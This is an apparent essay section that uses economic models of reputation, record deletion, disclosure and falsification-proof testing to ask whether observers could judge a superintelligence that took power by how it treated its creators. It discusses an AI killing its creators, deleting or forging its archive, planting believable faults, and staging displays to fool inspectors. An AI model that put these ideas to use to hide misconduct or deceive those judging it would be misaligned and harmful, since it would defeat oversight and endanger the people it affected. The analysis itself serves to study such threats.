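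A superintelligence in the seller's position would have a strong reason to behave well. If strangers even slightly suspected that it was sincerely kind, a few visible acts of kindness would be enough to build its reputation. But each doubling works only because customers know that a seller who had cheated would now have a bad entry on its record.

### A seller that deletes

In *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, the Northwestern University economist Harry Pei (2023) let the seller delete entries from its record. An honest type still always supplies good products and never deletes. An opportunistic type can delete a round's entry at the end of that round, for less than the extra cost of good products. In this example, good products cost the seller 0.5 and a deletion costs 0.1. Nobody can add a false entry or alter a real one.

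Customers see the remaining entries in order, but not how many are missing or how long the seller has been in business. They do know the average lifespan of sellers, because each seller has a small, fixed chance of going out of business after each round.

Without honest types, deletion destroys trust entirely. A seller with the most valuable possible record can't improve its position by supplying good products, so it will supply bad ones and delete the resulting entry. Customers foresee this and buy little, which makes even the best record worthless.

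If some sellers may be honest, opportunistic sellers do try to build a reputation. Customers trust a seller more the longer its clean record is, because only good products make it longer. Beyond a certain length, customers can be sure that the seller is honest, since no opportunist goes that far in equilibrium. An opportunist that did could sell bad products to trusting customers for 1.5 and pay 0.1 to delete each entry, earning 1.4 a round, more than it could get by being honest.

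Yet Pei proves that if sellers live long enough, the opportunist's payoff at the outset is at most

(1 − δ)c / δ

in every equilibrium, where c is the price of a deletion. With the numbers here, that is 0.0001, compared with at least 0.99 when nobody can delete. Over its whole life, the seller expects to gain about as much as one deletion costs.

### Why the reward disappears

Suppose sellers last a million rounds on average, and every opportunist that cheats at the start deletes the entry recording it. An opportunist would pay for a deletion only if customers were already buying a lot at least some of the time.

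1. A seller that cheats and deletes keeps exactly the record it had. Good products cost it 0.4 more than doing this, so it will supply them only if one more good entry raises its expected payoff per round by about 0.4 × 0.001, or 0.0004. That payoff can never exceed 1.4, so it can rise by this much only about 3,500 times. No opportunist will therefore collect more than about 3,500 good entries.

2. Short records look suspicious. An honest seller with ten entries has been in business for exactly ten rounds. An opportunist with ten entries may have been cheating and deleting for half a million. Since honest sellers also last a million rounds on average, very few of them are that young, and most short, clean records belong to old cheats.

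3. Customers will therefore buy a lot from a seller with no record only if they expect even opportunists to supply good products fairly often at that stage. If 1% of sellers are honest, opportunists must do so nearly half the time.

4. As the record grows, this frequency can fall only very slowly, by about one part in a million per entry. If it fell faster, opportunists would reach each longer record more often than they moved on from it. They would pile up there, and a longer record would be a worse sign than a shorter one. To fall from nearly a half to zero, the frequency needs about 500,000 entries, far more than the 3,500 that opportunists are willing to collect.

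The assumption must therefore be wrong. Some opportunists have to cheat in the first round and let the entry stand, and so lose all future trust. Once they have dropped out, the remaining short records become more believable, and customers can start to buy. But an opportunist will drop out only if carrying on is no better. A seller that drops out earns only what it gets from one bad sale. Those earnings can't be much more than the price of a deletion, or the seller would delete the entry and cheat again. So carrying on can't be worth much more than 0.1 in total either. A long record eventually brings large profits, but the seller must first sell at a loss for so long that those profits add almost nothing to its payoff at the start.

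This can happen even when a large majority of sellers are honest. If 99% are honest, opportunists initially need to supply good products only about 1% of the time, but that rate still takes about 10,000 entries to fall to zero. With longer lifespans, the result holds for any share of honest sellers below 100%.

An honest seller with the same payoffs as an opportunist can't earn more either, because an opportunist could copy everything it does. Averaged over sellers' whole lives, customers do almost as well as if they could see which sellers were honest, though the first customers of each honest seller miss out by buying too little. Strangers judging a superintelligence could therefore protect themselves reasonably well against cheats while giving kind agents almost no reward for their kindness.

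### Showing less and making deletion expensive

An honest seller might try to avoid this by promising to show only part of its record, such as the last ten entries or half of the total, so that short records no longer look suspicious. In the first version of the paper, Pei proved that such promises don't help much. A long-lived opportunist can't earn more than it would if customers saw no records, whatever honest sellers commit to disclose.

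How much the opportunist would earn then depends on how common honest sellers are. Customers without any information buy a lot only if more than half of sellers are honest. If 40% are, no disclosure policy can raise the opportunist's payoff much above zero. If 60% are, customers without information buy a lot, and the opportunist earns 1.5 every round by selling bad products, without having to delete anything. Secrecy restores trade in that case, but gives nobody a reason to behave well.

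Making deletion expensive works much better. *Online Appendix* (Pei 2026) shows that if a deletion costs more than good products do, a patient opportunist never deletes and again gets nearly its commitment payoff. The appendix also shows that the bad result still holds if customers arrive only in some rounds, if some of them leave no review, or if honest sellers and opportunists have different lifespans. These extensions matter for rare meetings between civilizations.

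### When everyone can edit

Rewards are also hard to sustain when both sides of every meeting have records they can edit. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2025) models a very large population where strangers meet in random pairs. Each either cooperates or cheats, and a signal of what they did, which may be wrong, goes on their record. Before the next meeting, they can remove signals from their record in one version of the model and add them in another. The next partner sees only the edited record.

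Very long-lived players almost never cooperate in either version. When players can remove signals, a player's prospects never get worse, because the player can always return to its earlier record. A player will therefore cooperate only if doing so improves its prospects enough to make up for the lost payoff, and those prospects can improve only so far. If cooperating always lowers a player's payoff for the round by 0.5, the best possible payoff in a round is 1.5, and δ is 0.999, a player will cooperate at most about 3,000 times in its life. Over an average lifespan of a million rounds, that is at most 0.3% of rounds.

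When players can add signals to their records, their prospects never improve, because they can already show today any record that would help them tomorrow. They will therefore cooperate only if cheating would make their prospects worse. But signals are sometimes wrong, so a player's prospects occasionally get worse even after it cooperates. Since prospects can fall only so far, cooperation eventually ends.

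The exception is a record that is always accurate and that players can only add to. Everybody can then cooperate as long as neither partner's record shows cheating. A hash chain can make a log add-only if an outsider holds the latest hash, but it can't make the entries accurate.

Players with intermediate lifespans can sometimes sustain some cooperation. If they can remove signals from their records, this requires that signals be fairly accurate and that a player gain more by cheating a partner who cooperates than one who cheats. In Pei's example, juniors have no good signals and seniors have at least one. Juniors cooperate with seniors and sometimes with each other, while seniors cheat everyone. Juniors accept this because one good signal will make them seniors too. If lives are very long, there are too few juniors to make seniority worth having.

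If players can add signals, the game must meet the opposite condition, that cheating gains more against a partner who cheats than against one who cooperates. Players with no bad signals then sometimes cooperate with one another, and nobody cooperates with players who have them.

### How well the models fit a superintelligence

A superintelligence would live very long, could easily delete evidence and would face judges who didn't know it. It resembles Pei's sellers in all three ways, most closely in how easily it could delete evidence.

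If all the evidence is on Earth, deleting it takes little enough energy to satisfy Pei's condition. Melting the crust would take about a minute of the Sun's output. If preserving Earth used a billionth of the Sun's remaining output, that would be about five years' worth, or 2.6 million times as much energy as melting the crust. A young AI that also fears being switched off would give up even more by behaving well.

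The assumption of a long life fits a superintelligence less well, because lifespan in the models is measured in meetings, not years. In the earlier example, two civilizations met after 600 million years. If a superintelligence met one new stranger every 600 million years until the expansion of space cut it off, about 150 billion years from now, it would meet only 250. The argument above needs an average lifespan of about 7,000 rounds when δ is 0.999 and 1% of sellers are honest. A superintelligence's lifespan might therefore be closer to the intermediate ones in Pei's second model, where some cooperation can survive.

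A superintelligence's patience also matters. Pei's strongest result assumes that the seller discounts the future for some reason besides the risk of going out of business, but a superintelligence might discount it only because of that risk. In that case, Pei shows, the opportunist's payoff still falls close to zero if honest types are rare. If honest types are common enough and sellers stay in business long enough, there are equilibria in which the opportunist gets nearly 1.4 in the example by cheating and deleting the record. Neither outcome would benefit the superintelligence's creators much.

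The strangers may also know more than Pei's customers do. A short record doesn't look suspicious if you don't know the seller's age. But an alien that had observed light from the takeover would know when the superintelligence's record should begin, which makes deletion less useful and reputation stronger.

Forgery has the opposite effect from deletion. Pei's sellers can't turn a bad entry into a good one, and he notes that if they could do this easily, opportunists would never supply good products. A superintelligence that can forge as easily as it deletes would have no reason to build an honest record. But forging takes much more knowledge than deleting, so Pei's assumption that sellers can't forge entries may be right for only some of the evidence.

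### One irreversible act

A seller chooses between good and bad products in every round, so one that deletes a bad sale looks like a younger honest seller. Deletion is less useful to a superintelligence, which can exterminate its creators only once. Every superintelligence had creators, so one whose record doesn't mention them wouldn't look like an honest agent of any age. It would probably have to replace the missing entry with a false one.

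It also makes Pei's limits on good behavior less worrying, because an agent that will do at most 3,000 good deeds in its life could still spare humanity if that counted as one of them. But sparing humanity is not really a single deed, since the superintelligence could kill everyone in any later year and needs a reason not to each year. If it could show visitors old recordings, it might build a good record for a few thousand years, then kill everyone and delete the record of the killing. Visitors who insisted on meeting living people would make this harder, since it would need new people, or convincing fakes, for every visit.

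On the other hand, a single act reveals less about character than repeated acts do. In Fudenberg and Levine's model, customers become convinced through repeated surprises, and the first may raise their estimate of the chance of honesty only from 1% to 2%. If strangers learn only that the superintelligence spared its creators, they might not trust it much, which weakens its reason to spare its creators.

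### Evidence it can't delete

The superintelligence cannot reach light that has left Earth or copies held by others. If these show how it treated its creators, deleting the record is harder than behaving well. By the result in Pei's appendix, its reward would then be nearly the same as in Fudenberg and Levine's model, where the record is complete. This gives it a strong incentive to treat its creators well, but only to the extent that the evidence would show any mistreatment and somebody examines it. If deletion fails only occasionally, the incentive may be too weak. In *Community Enforcement*, long-lived players still hardly ever cooperate if there is a high enough chance before each meeting that they will be able to delete their records.

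A superintelligence with little to gain from mistreating its creators is easier to deter than the players in Pei's model, because a failed attempt to delete its record could ruin it. Even if deletion rarely fails, the risk of exposure can make mistreatment a worse choice for it than decent treatment.

### Observers stronger than the agent

Pei's customers can only punish a cheat by buying less, which is why some opportunists can let a bad entry stand. A stronger civilization could destroy the superintelligence or take everything it owns, so admitting to mistreatment would be far more dangerous. The civilization might also recover evidence that the superintelligence thought it had deleted, which clearly favors good treatment. The harsher punishment gives the superintelligence more reason to behave well, but also more reason to hide what it did if it has already behaved badly.

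A stronger observer may also have no reason to reward good behavior. Customers buy more from an honest seller because they benefit from the purchase. A civilization that can take what it wants doesn't need a trustworthy partner. In the chain of civilizations, it shares only because a stronger one may later judge it too. If it believes it is the strongest, or that it can delete its own record, it will take from kind and unkind agents alike. A good reputation would then not help the superintelligence, even if its record were accurate.

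Once a superintelligence has made deals with other civilizations, their records of whether it kept its word may be better evidence for observers than its treatment of its creators. It can't easily delete those records, so it has a good reason to be honest with those civilizations, much as Fudenberg and Levine's seller does. It controls most of the evidence about how it treated its creators, so Pei's results are the better guide there. It could therefore deal scrupulously with strong parties while treating weak ones ruthlessly, and a trader about as strong as itself might not mind. The first civilization it met would have no other dealings to judge it by, so its treatment of humans would matter most to them.

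## What to infer from missing or flawless evidence

Unlike the customers in Pei's models, an observer who meets a superintelligence will notice if the record of how it treated its creators is missing. What the observer should conclude depends on how often a kind agent would also lack such a record.

### When silence means the worst

Two economics papers show that staying silent can be as damaging as admitting the worst. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist who sells boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller can say nothing or be vague, but he can't lie. If he promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If he promises nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. He therefore does best to state the true number. Milgrom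 (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result, which economists call unraveling, for a salesman whose customer assumes that whatever he leaves out is as bad as it could be.

Suppose there are three equally common kinds of agent. A deal with one that looked after its creators is worth 10 to an observer, a deal with one that neglected them is worth 4, and a deal with one that killed them is worth 0. Each agent can show genuine evidence or stay silent, and the observer offers what it expects the deal to be worth.

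1. If every agent is silent, the observer offers the average, about 4.7. Kind agents can get 10 by showing their evidence, so they do.
2. The silent agents are now neglectful ones and killers, worth 2 on average. Neglectful agents can get 4 by admitting what they did, so they do too.
3. Only killers are still silent, so the observer offers a silent agent nothing.

The reputation argument depends on this result, but every assumption behind the result could fail for a superintelligence. The most obvious is the assumption that agents can't lie. Grossman considers only claims that anyone can check for free, such as the weight of a diamond, but a superintelligence may be able to forge its record.

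Showing evidence may also harm the agent, perhaps by revealing valuable technology. Suppose the agent loses 3 by showing it. Kind agents still show theirs, but a neglectful agent would get 1 by doing so and 2 by staying silent, so it stays silent, as the killers do. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, find that such losses don't always prevent unraveling. If terrible outcomes are common enough, silence looks so bad that agents show their evidence despite the loss.

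An agent may also stay silent because it doesn't know what the observer likes. *Silence is safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2022) shows that cautious firms may say nothing when they are unsure what their audience values. A superintelligence that can't tell whether aliens prefer kind partners or ruthless ones might do the same.

The observer may be unable to take in all the evidence. Milgrom shows that if a buyer can absorb only a few facts, the salesman picks the most favorable ones, and the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst of those. Similarly, an inspector who lets the agent choose ten villages to show should assume that the other villages are no better off than the worst of the ten.

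Finally, the observer has to know that the evidence exists. Milgrom concedes that the buyer in his model can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

### When honest agents lose their evidence

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold forecasts that would change their firm's share price but not its earnings. In his model, investors don't know whether a manager has any information, and a manager who has none can't prove it. A manager with bad news can then pretend to have no news.

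Decay gives a guilty superintelligence the same excuse. Suppose that after a billion years any agent, however it behaved, has a 60% chance of having nothing left to show. Take 100 agents of each kind, and let showing evidence be free again. Forty kind agents and 40 neglectful ones still have evidence and show it. The silent group consists of 60 kind agents, 60 neglectful ones and all 100 killers, so a deal with a silent agent is worth

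(60 × 10 + 60 × 4 + 100 × 0) / 220 ≈ 3.8

If an agent stays silent when the observer asks, the probability that it is a killer rises from 33% to 45%, a much smaller increase than in Grossman's model.

| Chance that evidence has decayed | Value of a deal with a silent agent | Chance that a silent agent is a killer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 20% | 2.0 | 71% |
| 60% | 3.8 | 45% |
| 90% | 4.5 | 34% |

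Once the chance of decay passes two-thirds, silence is worth more than 4, so neglectful agents hide any evidence they have. The last row reflects this.

Decay also reduces the reward for kindness. With no decay, a kind agent gets 10 and a killer gets 0. At 60% decay, a kind agent gets about 6.3 on average, because it often has no evidence to show, and a killer gets 3.8. The difference shrinks from 10 to 2.5.

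But an agent could counter decay by copying its records every million years, so a billion years of age would explain missing records only if the agent hadn't kept copying them.

### Evidence that the agent destroyed

When someone loses evidence they should have kept, a court may tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavorable to them. Lawyers call the offense spoliation, and the article *Amended Rule 37(e)* defines it as destroying or significantly altering evidence, or failing to preserve it for someone else's use in a pending or reasonably foreseeable lawsuit.

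According to New York Courts' *4.18.1 Spoliation*, a party that wants this presumption as a sanction must show that the other side controlled the evidence and had a duty to preserve it, that it destroyed the evidence with a culpable state of mind, and that the evidence was relevant. Negligence can count as culpable. If the destruction was deliberate, the court presumes relevance.

Since December 2015, federal courts may presume that lost electronic records were unfavorable to the party that lost them only if that party meant to deprive the other side of the information (Allman, 2024, *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific "Intent to Deprive" Requirement*). Before that, several appeals courts had accepted negligence as sufficient grounds. The new rule leaves the law on physical evidence unchanged (*Rule 37(e)*, 2015).

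An observer could reasonably hold a superintelligence to a similar duty, because the superintelligence could foresee being asked. It will probably have read about this in letters and essays. The reputation argument also applies only to agents that think they may meet observers. An agent that never considered this would have a better excuse for losing its records, but fear of judgment wouldn't have restrained its behavior.

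An observer can draw an inference from missing evidence even if nobody had the authority to make the superintelligence preserve it. In law, a party owes the duty to preserve evidence to the court, and no court had power over the superintelligence when it wiped its archives. But the observer needs only an estimate of how often innocent agents lose all their evidence. Keeping a record is easy, since Turchin estimates that a few milligrams of matter could hold all the information about humans. If innocent agents that foresaw the question lose their evidence only 5% of the time, a silent agent in the example has a 91% chance of being a killer.

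Carelessness is also a less plausible explanation for missing records when a superintelligence kept them than when a company did. The observer should still ask whether a war or a rival could have destroyed the archive.

How fair it is to presume guilt from missing records depends partly on whether agents expect this. If kind agents expect it, they will preserve their records, and missing records will indicate guilt. If they expect leniency, they may not bother, and leniency will be the better policy. Distant observers can't announce their rule before a takeover they don't know about, so the agent has to guess what it will be. A cautious kind agent would keep good records, but a killer that expected to be presumed guilty without records would have a stronger reason to forge some.

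### Choosing what to demand

*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) studies how to test agents who can cheat. Its main example is car emissions testing, where manufacturers have installed software that makes a car run cleaner during the test than on the road. In the model, each agent has a true score, and the examiner wants to approve only scores of 0 or more. Every agent wants approval and can secretly feed the test a false score, which takes more resources the further it is from the truth. The examiner commits to a test beforehand, and the agents know how it works.

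Suppose true scores are spread evenly from −10 to 10, approval is worth 1 to the agent, and each point of exaggeration reduces its payoff by 0.2. If the pass mark is 0, agents with true scores between −5 and 0 gain by cheating. A pass mark of 5 prevents this. An agent with a true score of 1 would lose 0.8 by exaggerating four points to pass, which is less than approval is worth, so it does. An agent at −1 would lose 1.2, so it doesn't try. Approval therefore goes to every agent that deserves it, meaning those with true scores above 0, and to no others.

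The examiner therefore deliberately sets the passing mark too high and relies on deserving agents to cheat to reach it. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification" and prove that the best test must induce it. A test that prevented all cheating would either fail some deserving agents or pass more undeserving ones.

If each point of exaggeration lowers an agent's payoff by only 0.05, even a pass mark of 10 is too low. An agent at −1 could guarantee approval by exaggerating by 11 points, which would lower its payoff by 0.55 but still leave it 0.45 better off overall. The best test then approves an honest agent at −1 in 45% of cases, so that it gains nothing by exaggerating. If bad agents are common and exaggeration lowers their payoff little enough, the examiner must also reject some good agents. If exaggeration doesn't lower their payoff at all, no test of this sort gives any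 information.

An observer should demand more evidence than it needs. If it only wants to know whether the creators survived, it could ask for proof that they flourished, including family histories, free movement and private conversations aboard the observer's own ship. A superintelligence that had killed its creators would have to fabricate all of this, while one that had treated them well might alter only a few embarrassing details.

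Whether faking is worthwhile depends on how much the agent stands to lose by it compared with what it stands to gain. Suppose the aliens' approval is worth a thousandth of the agent's future, and a staged display uses a billionth. The display then uses only a millionth of what the approval is worth. But Perez-Richet and Skreta also count expected fines and damage to reputation among the losses from faking. If there is a 1% chance that the aliens will see through the display and ruin the agent, the expected loss is 1% of its future, or ten times what the approval is worth. The observer should therefore choose which evidence to demand by how likely it is to detect a fake, which favors evidence that the agent never controlled. Even when the agent loses nothing by faking, a test can work if it reveals how much the agent has falsified and the observer marks the results down accordingly.

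Testing an agent is harder if the examiner can't commit to the rules in advance, and a visitor from another star probably couldn't. Cetemen and Dilmé (2026), in *Dynamic Test Design*, study an examiner who can't commit to what it will do later. To deter manipulation, the examiner has to limit how intensively it tests. It then either waits a long time for the right answer or decides at once and risks a mistake. A visitor who planned to leave after a week would have to risk the mistake.

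### Records that are too good

An archive that passes every test may also be a bad sign. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyzes police line-ups in which every witness picks the suspect. It assumes that in a fair line-up, a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. But there is a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, and then witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty. Starting from even odds, three unanimous witnesses raise the probability of guilt to 94%. With ten, the probability is only 59%, and with twenty it is back to about 50%, because so much agreement almost certainly means that the line-up was biased.

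The Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, had a rule that a defendant went free if the judges voted unanimously to condemn him. Biologists have likewise argued for a century over Gregor Mendel's pea experiments, whose results fit his predictions suspiciously well.

Real archives contain mistakes because clerks misdate letters and basements flood. Suppose a genuine archive passes each consistency check 98% of the time. Of the agents that killed their creators, 90% are clumsy forgers whose archives pass each check 80% of the time, and 10% are experts whose archives pass 99.9% of the time. If the checks are otherwise independent, an observer who starts out 50% confident that an archive is genuine and finds no faults should update as follows.

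| Checks without a fault | Belief that the agent was kind |
|---|---|
| 10 | 81% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 50 | 79% |
| 100 | 59% |
| 200 | 18% |

Passing the early checks rules out clumsy forgers. After that, each further check the record passes makes an expert forger more likely. The probability that the superintelligence spared its creators falls well below 50%, unlike in the line-up, because here only a superintelligence that killed its creators would forge the record.

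An expert forger who knows that flawless records look suspicious will add faults, and can learn how many to add from genuine archives made before the takeover. The observer then can't detect the forgery by counting faults, and would have to check whether they have believable causes. A flood that ruined one town's birth records should also appear in the neighbors' letters and the insurance claims, so a convincing fault takes as much work as any other part of the forgery.

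The observer should also consider who kept the record. A human diary without a single error would be strange, but a superintelligence might keep perfect logs, so flawless logs don't count against it. An honest agent with an unusually tidy archive might be tempted to add a few errors, and if the observer noticed, the agent would look like a forger.

Plentiful evidence can be suspicious too if better evidence should have been easy to get. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) describes cases in which one more weak result in favor of a claim makes the claim less likely. Many weak results suggest that people have looked hard, and they should have found something stronger by now if the claim were true. The same reasoning applies if an agent claims it treated its creators well and offers a billion family photographs as evidence, but no living person.

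### When everything is cheap to fake

If all evidence is easy to fake, observers may stop asking for it, as one advocate of the reputation argument fears. Perez-Richet and Skreta's model supports this. When faking is free, the examiner ignores the test and approves everybody if the average agent is good enough, or nobody if it isn't. Either way, the examiner treats a kind agent the same as a killer, so reputation gives the agent no reason to be kind.

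Something similar has happened to job applications. Employers on the online labor market Freelancer.com used to value tailored proposals because they took effort to write. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that a proposal tailored one standard deviation better once improved a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less. This advantage fell sharply after language models made such proposals easy to produce. In the paper's simulation of a market where employers can learn nothing from proposals, they hire the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

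Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site after it introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023. The correlation between tailoring a letter and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, since employers couldn't distinguish them from letters written with it.

Employers instead relied more on workers' reputation scores, which summarize past jobs and are harder to fake. Cui and colleagues found no change in the total amount of hiring. Observers could likewise turn from the agent's archives to evidence held by others. But relying on past jobs helps established workers more than newcomers, and a superintelligence would be in the newcomer's position at its first contact.

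Inspections that rarely catch anyone can still deter an agent with little to gain from forgery, as calculated earlier. But an observer that expects to learn almost nothing from an inspection has little reason to spend resources on one, and an agent that expects this can forge its record carelessly.
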